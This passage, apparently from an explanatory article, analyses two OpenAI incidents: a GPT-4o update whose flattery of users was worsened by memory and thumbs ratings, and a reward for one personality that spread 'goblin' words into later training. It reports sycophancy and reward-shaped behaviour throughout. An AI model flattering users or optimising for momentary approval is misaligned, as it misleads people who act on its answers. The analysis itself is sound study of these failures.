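Research also supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory made the flattery worse for some users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. For GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the incident, it rose by 21.4 points.

### Where the faults lay

The two incidents need different remedies. The creature words began with a reward that OpenAI had designed for one personality, and machine-written answers then probably carried them into later training. Removing the reward and cleaning the training data addresses both causes. In GPT-4o, an important part of the error was in the users' ratings themselves, so collecting more ratings from the same users would not have corrected it. OpenAI needed a different kind of judgement, which its main reward signal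 had apparently provided until the update weakened that signal.

Human feedback wasn't the only cause, though, since OpenAI also chose how much weight to give it and combined it with other changes.

New human comparisons might not have caught the goblins either. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, so someone comparing two answers might well prefer the one with the goblin. The habit becomes annoying only over many conversations, and a preference pair doesn't show that repetition. Thumbs ratings are similarly limited, because they record how an answer feels at the time, not what happens when the user acts on it.

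### What the company's accounts can establish

OpenAI is the only source for most of these facts. Outsiders can confirm that the models behaved oddly, that the company withdrew the GPT-4o update, and that Codex carried an instruction about goblins. They can't check the share of mentions that came from Nerdy, the audit of reward signals, or the contents of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's accounts are still good evidence for what outsiders can't check, particularly where the company admits something embarrassing, such as releasing an update despite its testers' doubts.

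The two incidents are weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI calls its explanation of the GPT-4o incident an "early assessment" and doesn't report training a version of the update without the thumbs signal for comparison. Retiring Nerdy reduced goblin mentions, but this only confirms that Nerdy had been producing many of them, which was already clear from the usage figures. OpenAI also gives some numbers without a baseline, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or per thousand.

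Two published incidents are also not enough to estimate how often rewards go wrong in this way. Users noticed and complained about both problems, and a company has less reason to investigate or write about a change that nobody has noticed.
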